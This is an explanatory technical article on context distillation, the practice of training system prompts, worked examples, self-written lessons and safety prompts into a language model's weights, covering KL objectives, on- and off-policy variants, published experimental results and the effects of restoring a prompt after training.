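# Training Prompts and Agent Scaffolds into Model Weights

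## How behaviour supplied in a prompt is trained into a model

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It takes the text in its input, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The context and the model's weights together determine the probabilities. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same during inference, when the finished model is run.

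Developers can change a model's behaviour by adding text to its prompt or by training its weights further. Adding text is easier. The text may be a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages), a few worked examples, or a recipe for reasoning. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, usually run inside a scaffold, which consists of instructions, tools, and the control code that decides when to call the model and with what input. Added text helps only while it is in the prompt. Context distillation keeps the benefit by training the model to behave without the text the way it behaves with it.

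Thinking Machines Lab's *Prompt Distillation*, a guide to the AI company's training service, uses a prompt that tells a model to identify the language of a text and answer with one of thirteen codes, including "fr" for French, "hi" for Hindi, "ur" for Urdu and "ot" for anything else. With that prompt in its context, the model answers a French sentence with "fr". Without it, the model would probably translate the sentence or reply to it. The goal is to train the model to answer "fr" when its context contains only the sentence.

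### Why move a prompt into the weights

A prompt adds tokens to every call. *UniSD* (2026), a study of models trained on their own outputs, estimates that supplying worked examples adds roughly 500 to 1,500 tokens per query, while the trained model needs no extra tokens. In one experiment in *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), the model needed 11.1 times fewer tokens once training had replaced the instructions.

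The price argument is weaker than these figures make it look, because providers can store the computation for a repeated prompt and reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* lists stored tokens at a tenth of the normal input price, so a 1,500-token prompt costs about as much as 150 ordinary tokens. The discount applies only to text that stays the same from call to call, so it doesn't cover examples that the software looks up for each query.

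Caching also doesn't free up space in the context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. Snell and colleagues note that instructions and reasoning notes can be more than ten times as long as the task. A prompt's influence also tends to fade over a long conversation, and Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompt Baking* that training the prompt into the weights reduces this fading.

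Training a prompt into the weights makes the behaviour harder to change. Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but each new context needs its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls too slow for interactive use. Bhargava and colleagues report runs as short as five minutes, so training time depends a good deal on the prompt and the model. The approach suits instructions that rarely change.

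### The recipe

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the name "context distillation", for a way of training in a long prompt meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. The procedure has changed little since. For the language labels it goes like this:

1. Gather tasks. Here that means a pile of texts in many languages. Nobody has to label them.
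2. Run the teacher, a model with the prompt in its context, on every text. Record its answers or, better, the probabilities it gives to the possible tokens.
3. Train the student on the same texts with the prompt removed, so that its answers or probabilities move towards the teacher's. The student often starts out with the same weights as the teacher; Thinking Machines Lab uses one Qwen model for both.
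4. Test the student on new texts, still without the prompt.

The student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, including any mistakes. Researchers call the prompt privileged context because the teacher has it during training and the student does not. Withholding it from the student is essential. *P^2O* (2026), a method that optimises prompts and weights together, compares its recipe with a variant that trains the model with the helpful template still in the input. That variant improves the model's answers when the template is present, but it does not explicitly transfer the improvement to the task without the template, and the model can remain dependent on it.

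Training the model on the text of the prompt itself would be simpler, but it would make the model more likely to produce similar text, not to behave as if the prompt were in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy example. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will expect 64 next, whereas a model trained on the sequence 1 to 63 becomes good at counting but does not open with 64. Likewise, a model trained on the words of the label prompt would get better at writing label prompts.

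Recording full probabilities is difficult in practice because a vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, and the teacher assigns a probability to each of them at every position. Askell and colleagues kept the 50 most probable tokens and grouped the rest into one extra category. Snell and colleagues approximated the distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

### The objective

Write θ for the old weights and θ′ for the new ones. The student should satisfy

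P_θ′(output | task) ≈ P_θ(output | prompt, task)

where the vertical bar means "given". The right-hand side is the old model with the prompt, and it stays fixed. Training adjusts θ′ to bring the left-hand side as close to it as possible, on average over the tasks.

"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of answers,

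KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over every answer x. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. For outputs longer than one token, the loss adds up or averages one such term per position. The measure is lopsided: KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) generally differ. With the teacher first, researchers speak of forward KL, the version that Askell and colleagues and Bhargava and colleagues minimise. With the student first it is reverse KL.

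Suppose someone types a line of Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, which makes the two languages hard to tell apart. Call the answers "hi", "ur" and "ot" A, B and C. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Neither student in the table can match these probabilities exactly.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
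| Student 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student 2 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The values are in nats because the logarithms are natural. Lower is better, so Student 2 scores better on forward KL and Student 1 on reverse KL.

This is because forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. The largest forward KL term comes from Student 1 nearly dropping B, and is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or about 1.57. The largest reverse KL term comes from Student 2 putting a third of its probability on C, which the teacher all but rules out, and is 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.02), or about 0.93. Textbooks call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Which student is better depends on the use. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, a label drawn at random from Student 1 is right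 about 48% of the time, compared with about 33% for Student 2, but Student 1 almost never gives the label Urdu.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches its teacher perfectly. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that near a match the two losses also push the weights in the same direction, so the choice matters only while student and teacher differ substantially. In context distillation they can differ a lot at the start, even with identical weights, because the prompt changes the teacher's output so much. For example, a student without the label prompt might give "fr" a one-in-a-million chance as the reply to a French sentence, while the prompted teacher gives it a probability of nearly 1. Forward KL pushes a token's score by the difference between the two probabilities, which here is nearly 1. Reverse KL multiplies the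 push by the student's own probability, so the push almost vanishes. Reverse KL therefore works best on behaviour that the student already produces occasionally.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects how varied the student's output is. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student fully trained with forward KL has higher entropy (a more spread-out distribution) than its teacher, and that the difference equals the KL remaining between them. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy. This becomes risky when the teacher shares the student's weights and changes with them, because the privileged context already narrows the teacher's output and each round can narrow it further. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs on chemistry questions, reverse KL made the entropy collapse.

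### Whose outputs the student trains on

At each position, the loss compares the teacher's and student's predictions after the same earlier tokens. These tokens come from the teacher or another outside source in off-policy training, while the student generates them in on-policy training.

The simplest off-policy method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example outputs and adjust the weights to make each token in them more probable. This minimizes forward KL, estimated from samples. If a teacher answers "hi" half the time and "ur" half the time, the data will contain that mixture. In standard reinforcement learning (RL), which is on-policy, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For the labels, the score could be 1 for the right code and 0 for anything else. SFT provides a target at every token,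 whereas RL often provides only one score for a whole attempt, which doesn't show where the error was in a long solution.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a combination of the two in which the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prompts. The student answers without the prompt. The teacher then processes the prompt, the task and the student's answer, and computes token probabilities at every position in the answer. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

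The case for on-policy training is that errors compound. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs may make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and must then continue from a situation its training didn't cover. This matters little when the output is a language label of one or two tokens, but much more when an agent is fifty steps into a job.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Ye and colleagues report better results than off-policy context distillation on nearly all their tasks, but their baseline differs in both its training data (the teacher's outputs) and its loss (forward KL). In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the two separately while training small models to imitate larger ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% on-policy and 73% off-policy.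 Across configurations, accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. On-policy data did help on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle. The team had trained the teachers on each task and gave them no privileged prompt, so the results apply to context distillation only by analogy. Still, they are good reason to doubt any comparison that changes both the data source and the direction of KL.

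### What it is not

The word "distillation" comes from the older practice of copying a large model into a small one, where the teacher and student have different weights but receive the same input. In context distillation as Snell and colleagues define it, the teacher and student start with the same weights but receive different inputs, so whatever the student gains must come from the context. Developers can combine the two methods by giving the prompt to a larger teacher, but then the student's improvement may come as much from the teacher's size as from the prompt.

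Another related method shortens the prompt but keeps it in the context. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, place a special "gist" token after the prompt and block all later tokens from drawing on anything before it. The model's activations at the gist token then have to carry whatever the prompt contributed, and software can store and reuse them. This compressed prompts by up to 26 times and cut computation by up to 40%, but cut running time by only 4.2%. Once the model has learned to compress, it can handle a new prompt without further training, which context distillation cannot do. Compression loses some fidelity. On unfamiliar prompts written by people, an AI judge preferred the gist version of Meta's LLaMA-7B to an uncompressed control 45.8% of the time, where 50% would be parity. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*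 (2025) instead trains one token to replace one particular prompt. Both methods still need something in the context on every call, and the model loses the behaviour if it is removed.

### Three tests

To internalize a behaviour is to make it available from the weights alone. Three tests show how far a training method has managed that.

The obvious measure is how well the trained model performs without the prompt, compared with the original model with and without it. Snell and colleagues tested this on ten language tasks, scoring answers by word overlap with a reference. The prompted teacher scored 43.4. Without instructions, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

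A gain on this test does not prove that the prompt's content got into the weights. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) used generic instructions with no task knowledge as the privileged context. Performance still improved, and the improvement accompanied a drop in the teacher's entropy caused by the instructions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control, in which researchers replaced the matching worked solution in the teacher's context with an unrelated one. The gains from forward KL did not depend on having the matching solution. A convincing experiment should therefore include a dummy prompt as a control.

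Training a prompt into a model may weaken its general skills. Bhargava and colleagues trained in worked examples for one benchmark at a time, tested each model on the others, and found a drop of at most 3.4%. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate, the size of each training step, mattered far more than whether the data was on-policy or off-policy. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks moved by no more than 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

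Training a prompt into a model can also make the model apply the prompted behaviour where it isn't wanted. The label model, for example, may answer "en" when asked for the capital of France. Snell and colleagues found a version of this problem when they trained a model to perform one of four classification tasks according to a numbered tag, then shuffled the tags and trained again. When each tag appeared in training only with its own task's inputs, the model performed the matching task 68% of the time with the right tag and 61% with the wrong one. It had mostly learned to recognise the kind of input and ignore the tag. Pairing every tag with inputs from all four tasks lowered the wrong-tag figure to 16%, with no loss of accuracy under the right tag.

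The last test is to give the trained model its original guidance again. Bhargava and colleagues found that this often helped. On several benchmarks, models that had a prompt trained in and then received it again beat the original prompted model. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found mostly the opposite. In eight of its 14 combinations of model and task, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that had been right without it. A small Llama model scored 74.8% on medical exam questions without its prompt and 65.3% with it. In a navigation game, another model lost 41% of the games it had won without hints when the hints were restored.

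The two teams used different models, prompts and training methods, so nobody can yet say which difference is responsible. Bhargava and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights with forward KL on the teacher's outputs, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights with reverse KL on the student's outputs. Wang and colleagues blame the objective, which constrains only what the student does without the prompt. They added a second term that pushes the student's output with the prompt closer to its output without the prompt. This reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, though each result comes from a single training run. The extra term can also hurt performance when the prompt is still useful. With the hints restored, one student won 86.5% of its games after ordinary training but 70.1% after training with the extra term.

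## System prompts and lessons from past attempts

Text that stays the same for every task, such as a system prompt or a list of general lessons a model has written about its earlier attempts, is the easiest to train into a model. Because the text never varies, a student model can in principle learn to match the prompted teacher exactly without having the text in its own prompt.

A student can't match its teacher as closely when the teacher's extra text changes with each task. Suppose the teacher in the language-label example also gets a note about where the writer lives. For the same ambiguous line, it answers "hi" when the note names Delhi and "ur" when the note names Karachi. The student receives only the line. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best such a student can do under forward KL is match the average of the teacher's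 distributions. If the two notes are equally common and the teacher is certain each time, the student assigns 50% probability to each label. This leaves a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, that further training can't remove.

### Early experiments

Snell and colleagues treated context distillation as a general way to train a model, and tried it on instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In their method, the developer writes a long template for the teacher, a short one for the student, and a rule for which part of the teacher's output the student should copy. If the rule keeps only the final answer, the student learns to skip the intermediate steps. In one test, a small teacher model added eight-digit numbers with 93% accuracy by writing out each step. The student's accuracy without the steps rose from 0% to 95%.

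Worked examples also transferred well. The team gave a code model eight examples of English questions turned into database queries. With the examples in its context, the model got 28.2% of new queries right. Distillation raised its accuracy without them from 0.3% to 27.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight examples reached only 18.9%. Distillation likely did better because the student trains on many new questions that the teacher has answered, not just the original eight.

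A prompt has to help the teacher before it can help the student. Snell and colleagues trained written explanations into a student on ten language tasks, and the student improved most where the explanations had helped the teacher most (correlation 0.75). They say the teacher's score is generally an upper limit on the student's, except when the student learns from several contexts at once. For example, some databases had such long descriptions that only four examples fit in the context window. Training on random sets of four from a pool of eight raised accuracy on these databases from 14.2% to 16.2%.

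Bhargava and colleagues call the procedure "baking". They have the prompted model answer a varied set of questions, then train a small add-on to the weights to give the same token probabilities without the prompt. They baked in worked examples for six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and common sense. On each, the baked model scored within 1.4 percentage points of the original model with the examples in its context. Models with baked-in instructions came within 8% of the prompted model, and the method also worked for short news reports. Stopping the training early gives a weaker effect. Partway through baking an "always sad" prompt, the model wrote moderately sad text rather than alternating between neutral and miserable text.

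In a variant called Prompt Pursuit, the teacher is the current student with the prompt added back, so the teacher's outputs change as the student learns to match them. In preliminary runs on instruction-following tasks, the final accuracy was 15–40% higher than that of the original prompted model.

Both teams reach the new weights by gradient descent, in many small steps. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) calculate the change more directly. They run Google's Gemma 3 1B with and without an instruction on about ten examples, measure how the instruction alters the activations in each layer, and solve a least-squares problem for the weight change that best reproduces the difference. Each token has its own exact solution, so one fixed change has to be a compromise. On sums and products of three digits, the altered model and the prompted one both scored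 100%. When the altered model rewrote toxic comments, toxicity fell from 90.5% to 6.2%, against 6.7% with the prompt, though the rewrites kept a little less of the meaning. It named the right capital for only 47.6% of countries, against 79.0% with the prompt. The method also overfits to wording. With a made-up dictionary of 32 entries added to its weights, the model correctly answered 91% of questions in the phrasings used for the calculation and 43% in new ones.

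### Training on the student's own answers

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, moved the procedure onto the student's own outputs. In their on-policy context distillation, described earlier, the student answers a task x without the prompt c, and a teacher that sees c scores each token of the answer y. The teacher's weights stay frozen. At each position t, the loss is the reverse KL

Σ P_student(v | x, y before t) · log [P_student(v | x, y before t) / P_teacher(v | c, x, y before t)]

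where the sum runs over the 256 tokens v that the student rates most probable. Training reduces the average over all positions.

If the student assigns a token a probability of 60% and the teacher assigns it 10%, that token adds 0.6 × ln 6, or about 1.08, to the loss, and training makes the student produce that token less often. A token outside the student's top 256 adds nothing to the loss, even if the teacher assigns it a high probability.

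The researchers tried this on two kinds of text. The first was system prompts that MetaSPO, an automated prompt-writing method, had optimised for medical exam questions and for spotting offensive or hateful posts. The second was lessons that a model had written after attempting mathematics problems or playing two small text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6 × 6 grid. The researchers removed the rules from the game descriptions, so the model had to work them out.

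The table gives accuracy or games won, in percent. "Off-policy" is the older recipe, which trains the student on the teacher's outputs using forward KL. The teacher and student are the same size in every row.

| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
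| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, lessons | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, lessons | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, lessons | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

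The medical prompt contains no medical information. It describes a "knowledgeable and analytical assistant" and asks for a careful comparison of the options and a reasoned answer, so any benefit must come from how the model approaches the question. The safety prompt lists guidelines on facts, tone and balance, and also specifies the format of the final yes or no. Format may explain why the small Llama model scored only 30.7% without the prompt, since random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Wang and colleagues later measured the same model at 60.8% without a prompt on nearly the same test, so the jump to 83% probably overstates how much its judgement improved.

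The model produces the lessons by attempting a problem, reading its attempt and writing down general advice, without being told the right answer. It does this for 30 problems in turn, and the lists are combined into one long context. Some of the mathematical advice is correct and standard, such as the rule that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The advice for the games is rougher. For example, one Frozen Lake lesson describes the holes as walls, which is wrong but still keeps the player out of them.

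Past attempts need to be turned into lessons before they help. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics validation set fell from 75.1% to 70.5% with its raw past solutions in the context, but rose to 77.4% with lessons. The choice of lessons also matters. The lessons in the table are the ones that scored best among 300 candidates on separate validation problems. On Frozen Lake, randomly chosen lessons gave 20.2% in the context and 26.5% after on-policy training. Selecting the best lessons raised the prompted score by 11 points, and on-policy training added another 7.

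The advantage over the older recipe is less certain. Each game test had only 128 games, so the 38.3% against 35.2% on Frozen Lake is 49 wins against 45, and the margin on Sokoban is three wins. The medical results are firmer, with gains of 1.5 to 5.3 points on 500 questions for all three models. Because the data source and the direction of KL both differ between the two recipes, it's unclear which change helped.

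Ye and colleagues compared their frozen teacher with one that shares the student's weights as they change. With the moving teacher, the Sokoban score fell from 53.9% to 18.8%, a medical score fell from 56.8% to 50.0%, and some runs diverged. Prompt Pursuit also uses a moving teacher and reportedly improved on the prompt, but it minimises forward KL. This difference fits Zucchet and Linderman's finding that reverse KL can make the output distribution collapse when the teacher moves with the student, although nobody has compared the two losses on the same prompt.

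The other experiment measured forgetting. After training on the safety prompt, the on-policy student kept its medical accuracy and ended about 4 points above the off-policy student. For students trained on selected lessons, the on-policy advantage on a general instruction-following test was at most 1.3 points. On-policy training doesn't always preserve other skills, though. When Wang and colleagues used the same method to train a Llama model on a medical prompt, its safety accuracy fell substantially.

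### Repeating the cycle

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, trains a model in repeated rounds, since a better model makes better attempts to draw lessons from. In each round, the model plays games, writes lessons from the records of those games, and trains on the lessons with on-policy context distillation. The improved model then plays the games for the next round.

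The design assumes that the company training a model can't access the environment where customers use it, so training needs only the recorded games. The software cuts each record off just before one of the model's moves. The student writes only that move, and a frozen teacher with the lessons in its context scores it. Nobody has to supply a reward or a label, because the games' text replies (a wall, a hole, the goal) already contain the information used in the lessons.

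Pass rates on Frozen Lake and Sokoban rose from round to round. Within a round, adding lessons to the context helped at first and then stopped helping, but training the lessons into the weights raised the score past that plateau. Qwen3-1.7B's answers also got shorter, falling to about 70% of their original length by the third round on Frozen Lake.

The first-round figures show how much depends on what goes into the teacher's context.

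| Game and model | Text in the teacher's context | In context (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B (7.5% without help) | Raw game records | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| | The model's own lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B (7.3% without help) | Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| | The model's own lessons | 23.8 | 31.1 |

A small model gained more from its own lessons than from a larger model's. Ye and colleagues had seen something similar in mathematics, where smaller Qwen models could score lower with lessons from Qwen3-8B in their context. The smaller models did improve when distilled from the 8B model with the lessons in its context, though some of that gain may come from the teacher's size.

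The environments are small, and "deployment" here means playing the same simple game thousands of times. The loop has not been tested with customers who want different things, or with records that contain bad advice. An error in the lessons would be trained into the weights and affect the next round's games. The results show that the cycle can run for two or three rounds without labels when the games give clear feedback.

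### Why a student can beat its own teacher

In every row of the results from Ye and colleagues, the trained student scores higher than the prompted model it learned from. This is puzzling because, with a fixed prompt and the same starting weights, a student that reduced the loss to zero would behave exactly like its teacher and get the same score. Any improvement over the teacher must come from an imperfect match. On-policy training alone can't explain the improvement, because the off-policy students also score higher than the teacher in all nine rows.

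Ye and colleagues point to the extra practice the student got by training on different problems from those that produced the teacher's lessons. Dong and colleagues add that the teacher acts as a kind of grader. It may be better at rating the student's moves than at finding good moves itself, in which case the student could learn from its ratings to play better than the teacher does.

Sharpening is another candidate. Suppose the prompted model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. A student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will be right every time, without having learned anything new. Reverse KL encourages this concentration. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* found that the entropy of the student's output collapsed under both on-policy and off-policy context distillation, so off-policy students may sharpen too.

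Part of the surplus comes from how Ye and colleagues chose which copies of the student to report. They saved a copy every two training steps, or 25 per run. For mathematics and the games they reported the copy with the highest test score, and for the system prompts the average of the best three. They had no set of copies to choose from for the prompted teacher. On 128 games, chance alone moves a score of 35% by about 4 points in either direction, so the best of 25 copies will look better than it is. This could explain much of the 5.5-point surplus on Sokoban, but hardly the 10 points that two models gained on medical questions.

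Later runs by Wang and colleagues make the student's advantage over its prompted teacher look less general. They built on the same code and averaged the last three saved copies, whatever their scores. In 12 of their experiments the teacher and student were the same model, and the student beat its prompted teacher in only two. They also had better system prompts, optimised separately for each model. On medical questions, their prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B to 79.2%, compared with 72.2% for Ye and colleagues' prompt, yet the two trained students scored almost the same, at 77.1% and 76.7%. For the other two models that both teams tested on medical questions, the better prompt went with a slightly worse student. Comparisons across papers are rough, but these suggest that the quality of the prompt had little to do with the student's final score. If so, a student is more likely to beat its prompted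 teacher when the prompt is weak.

Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence that the surplus over the prompted model can be real. They fixed the number of training steps in advance, evaluated the last copy and averaged over ten random seeds. Their students still beat the prompted model by 3 to 7 points when the lessons were the model's own. Their test with raw game records also works as a partial control. Training on those records left the model at 7.8%, almost where it started, which suggests that the gains don't come from adding just any text.

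Other work on self-distillation shows that a gain in accuracy can mislead, because a student can improve while moving away from its teacher. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn mathematics from a teacher with the worked solution in its context. Training with plain forward KL brought the student closer to the teacher but lowered its accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% on competition problems, and its answers shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. A popular version of the method caps each token's contribution to the loss at a very small value. With the cap, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, but its answers more than doubled in length and it moved away from the teacher.

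The cap reverses the direction of training. It cancels the push on tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and leaves the push on the rest. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, plain forward KL pulls the first token towards 80%. With the cap, the formula that He and colleagues derive gives that token a target of 40%, so training makes it less likely. They then pushed students away from the teacher on purpose, and the 8B model reached 73.3%. It still reached 71.5% when the teacher's context contained solutions to unrelated problems. The students had learned to reason at greater length, and the content of the solutions made little difference.

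This can't explain the game results, where answers got shorter as scores rose, and Ye and colleagues' loss has no such cap. But they report no run with a dummy prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the medical and safety prompts came from their content.

Training a student on its own attempts also has limits. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* sorted mathematics problems by how often the untrained student solved them in 128 tries. On-policy distillation beat off-policy distillation on problems the student solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it never solved, on-policy training barely helped, even though the notes clearly helped the teacher, while off-policy training helped a good deal.

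A second experiment, which trained models on made-up facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, shows why. Off-policy training taught all four lengths quickly, while on-policy training taught the short answers first and the long ones much later. In on-policy training, the teacher can only correct what the student writes, so the second word of an unfamiliar answer gets useful training only once the student has begun to produce the first. On-policy training still came out slightly ahead on Frozen Lake, even though the student won only 6.3% of its games at the start. Each move in that game is one of four words, so the student was bound to produce good moves now and then.

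### When the prompt comes back

A model may be given a prompt that has already been trained into it, either because a customer leaves the old text in place or because a developer adds it back in the hope of a further gain. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that including the prompt again did harm in eight of 14 combinations of model and task.

The loss explains how this can happen. Training minimises

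KL(P_student(· | x) ‖ P_teacher(· | c, x))

which involves the student without the prompt and the teacher with it. The student with the prompt, P_student(· | c, x), appears nowhere. When student and teacher start from the same weights, the prompted student is identical to the teacher before training. Every update then changes weights that both kinds of input share, and nothing in the loss registers what this does to the prompted answers.

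Restoring a prompt after training it into the weights could apply its effect twice. For example, a prompt might raise the chance of flagging a borderline post from 20% to 50%. After training, the student flags such posts 50% of the time without the prompt. If restoring the prompt shifts the odds by the same factor again, the rate rises to 80%, and the model starts flagging harmless posts. Real models may not follow this arithmetic exactly, but Bhargava and colleagues found that restoring a trained-in prompt strengthened its effect.

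The evidence for harm is strongest on the medical and safety questions, because the model always gave its most probable answer there, so any change in its answers came from the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B lost 15.7% of its correct medical answers this way. In the games, the model picked moves partly at random, so some games would have gone differently on a second try even with the same prompt. The highest figure, the 41% of won Frozen Lake games that turned into losses, needs particular care because that model won 52.6% of all games with the hints restored. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, it would have lost about 47% of the games it had won before. The drop in its overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is better evidence that the hints did damage.

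The remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β · KL(P_student(· | x) ‖ P_student(· | c, x))

The first distribution is held fixed in this term, so the term can only move the prompted answers towards the unprompted ones. Its weight β was 0.5 in most runs. It adds only one pass through the model per step, because it reuses answers the student has already written. On average, restoring the prompt can change the chance of a correct answer by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence over whole answers, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

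The share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 points on average across all 14. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, it fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, while accuracy without it stayed at about 75%. In one Sokoban experiment, the share fell from 35.7% to 2.4%. The term also helped slightly when the teacher's context came from a workflow that looks up examples for each question.

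In the two exceptions, one on mathematics and one on Frozen Lake, the prompt still improved results after ordinary training. The Frozen Lake student won 73.4% of its games without hints, well below its score with them. Anchoring its behaviour with hints to its weaker behaviour without them caused the loss described earlier and raised the score without hints by only 1.1 points. A developer should therefore check whether the prompt still helps before adding the anchoring term.

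The details of the anchor term matter. Wang and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. On medical questions, prompted accuracy dropped sharply early in training, to about 66%, then slowly recovered. Their explanation is that the prompted and unprompted student can settle on different plausible answers from the teacher, so both match the teacher fairly well but still disagree with each other. Reversing the direction of KL in the anchor term worked even less well, and the resulting model performed worse than one with no anchor.

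Bhargava and colleagues often saw a gain from restoring a prompt after baking it in. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, a Llama 3 model with worked examples both baked in and in its context scored 1.4 points above the 79.6% its developer published for the same examples. Their findings differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because the teams made different comparisons. Bhargava and colleagues compared the baked model with its prompt to the original model with the prompt, while Wang and colleagues compared the trained model with and without the prompt. A trained model could outperform the original when both have the prompt, yet do no better with the prompt than without it.

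Wang and colleagues' published scores also allow the first comparison, and the disagreement remains. With the prompt restored, their trained students beat the same model's original prompted score in 4 of 14 cases and fell below it in 10. The training methods differ, and a small add-on trained with forward KL may disturb the prompted behaviour less than an update to all the weights.

The prompts differ too, and this may matter just as much. Many of Bhargava and colleagues' prompts call for something that is hard to overdo, such as sadness, a persona or careful working in a mathematics problem, so applying them twice does little harm. The safety prompt requires the model to judge where to draw a line, and applying it twice can move the line too far. Neither team has tried the other's prompts.

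## Safety rules and constitutions

Safety rules are harder to train into a model than a prompt for exam questions, because nobody can list all the cases they must cover. Some users will try to get around them, and an agent may face choices its developers never imagined. Since 2021, developers have trained example conversations, short safety prompts, written policies and long statements of principle into models. Each time, the difficulty has been getting the behaviour to generalise to situations outside the training data.

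### Example conversations and safety prompts

The prompt that Askell and colleagues used for the first context distillation was a set of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. It contained no rules. Two of the researchers wrote it informally, before they had built any tests. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in these conversations, but models given the prompt often refused such requests anyway. They had apparently inferred a general character from the examples, and larger models did this better.

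The team then trained the prompt into models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each model continued 1,000 opening passages, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored how toxic the continuations were. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. Prompting and distillation both reduced toxicity. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and in the largest models the two methods worked about equally well. Contractors who chatted with both kinds of model preferred the one with the prompt in its context about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation loses something.

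They also worried that a model trained to imitate an ideal assistant would imply that it has abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a more selective version of the method, which Meta used for its chat model. The team collected requests that annotators had written to provoke unsafe answers. They put a "preprompt" such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of each request, sampled a response, and trained the model to give that response without the preprompt. Because the annotators had labelled the requests by type of risk, the team could also write preprompts that set out the steps of a good answer for each type.

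These tailored preprompts raised the responses' scores from a safety reward model, which is trained on human judgements to rate how safe a response is. The scores are only a rough guide to quality. In one published example, the user asks for a silly guide to convincing someone that the moon landing was faked. The tailored preprompt instructs the model to refute the misinformation immediately and provide evidence, but the reply recommends fact-checking and never mentions the moon. With a generic preprompt, the model at least writes that the landing was not faked.

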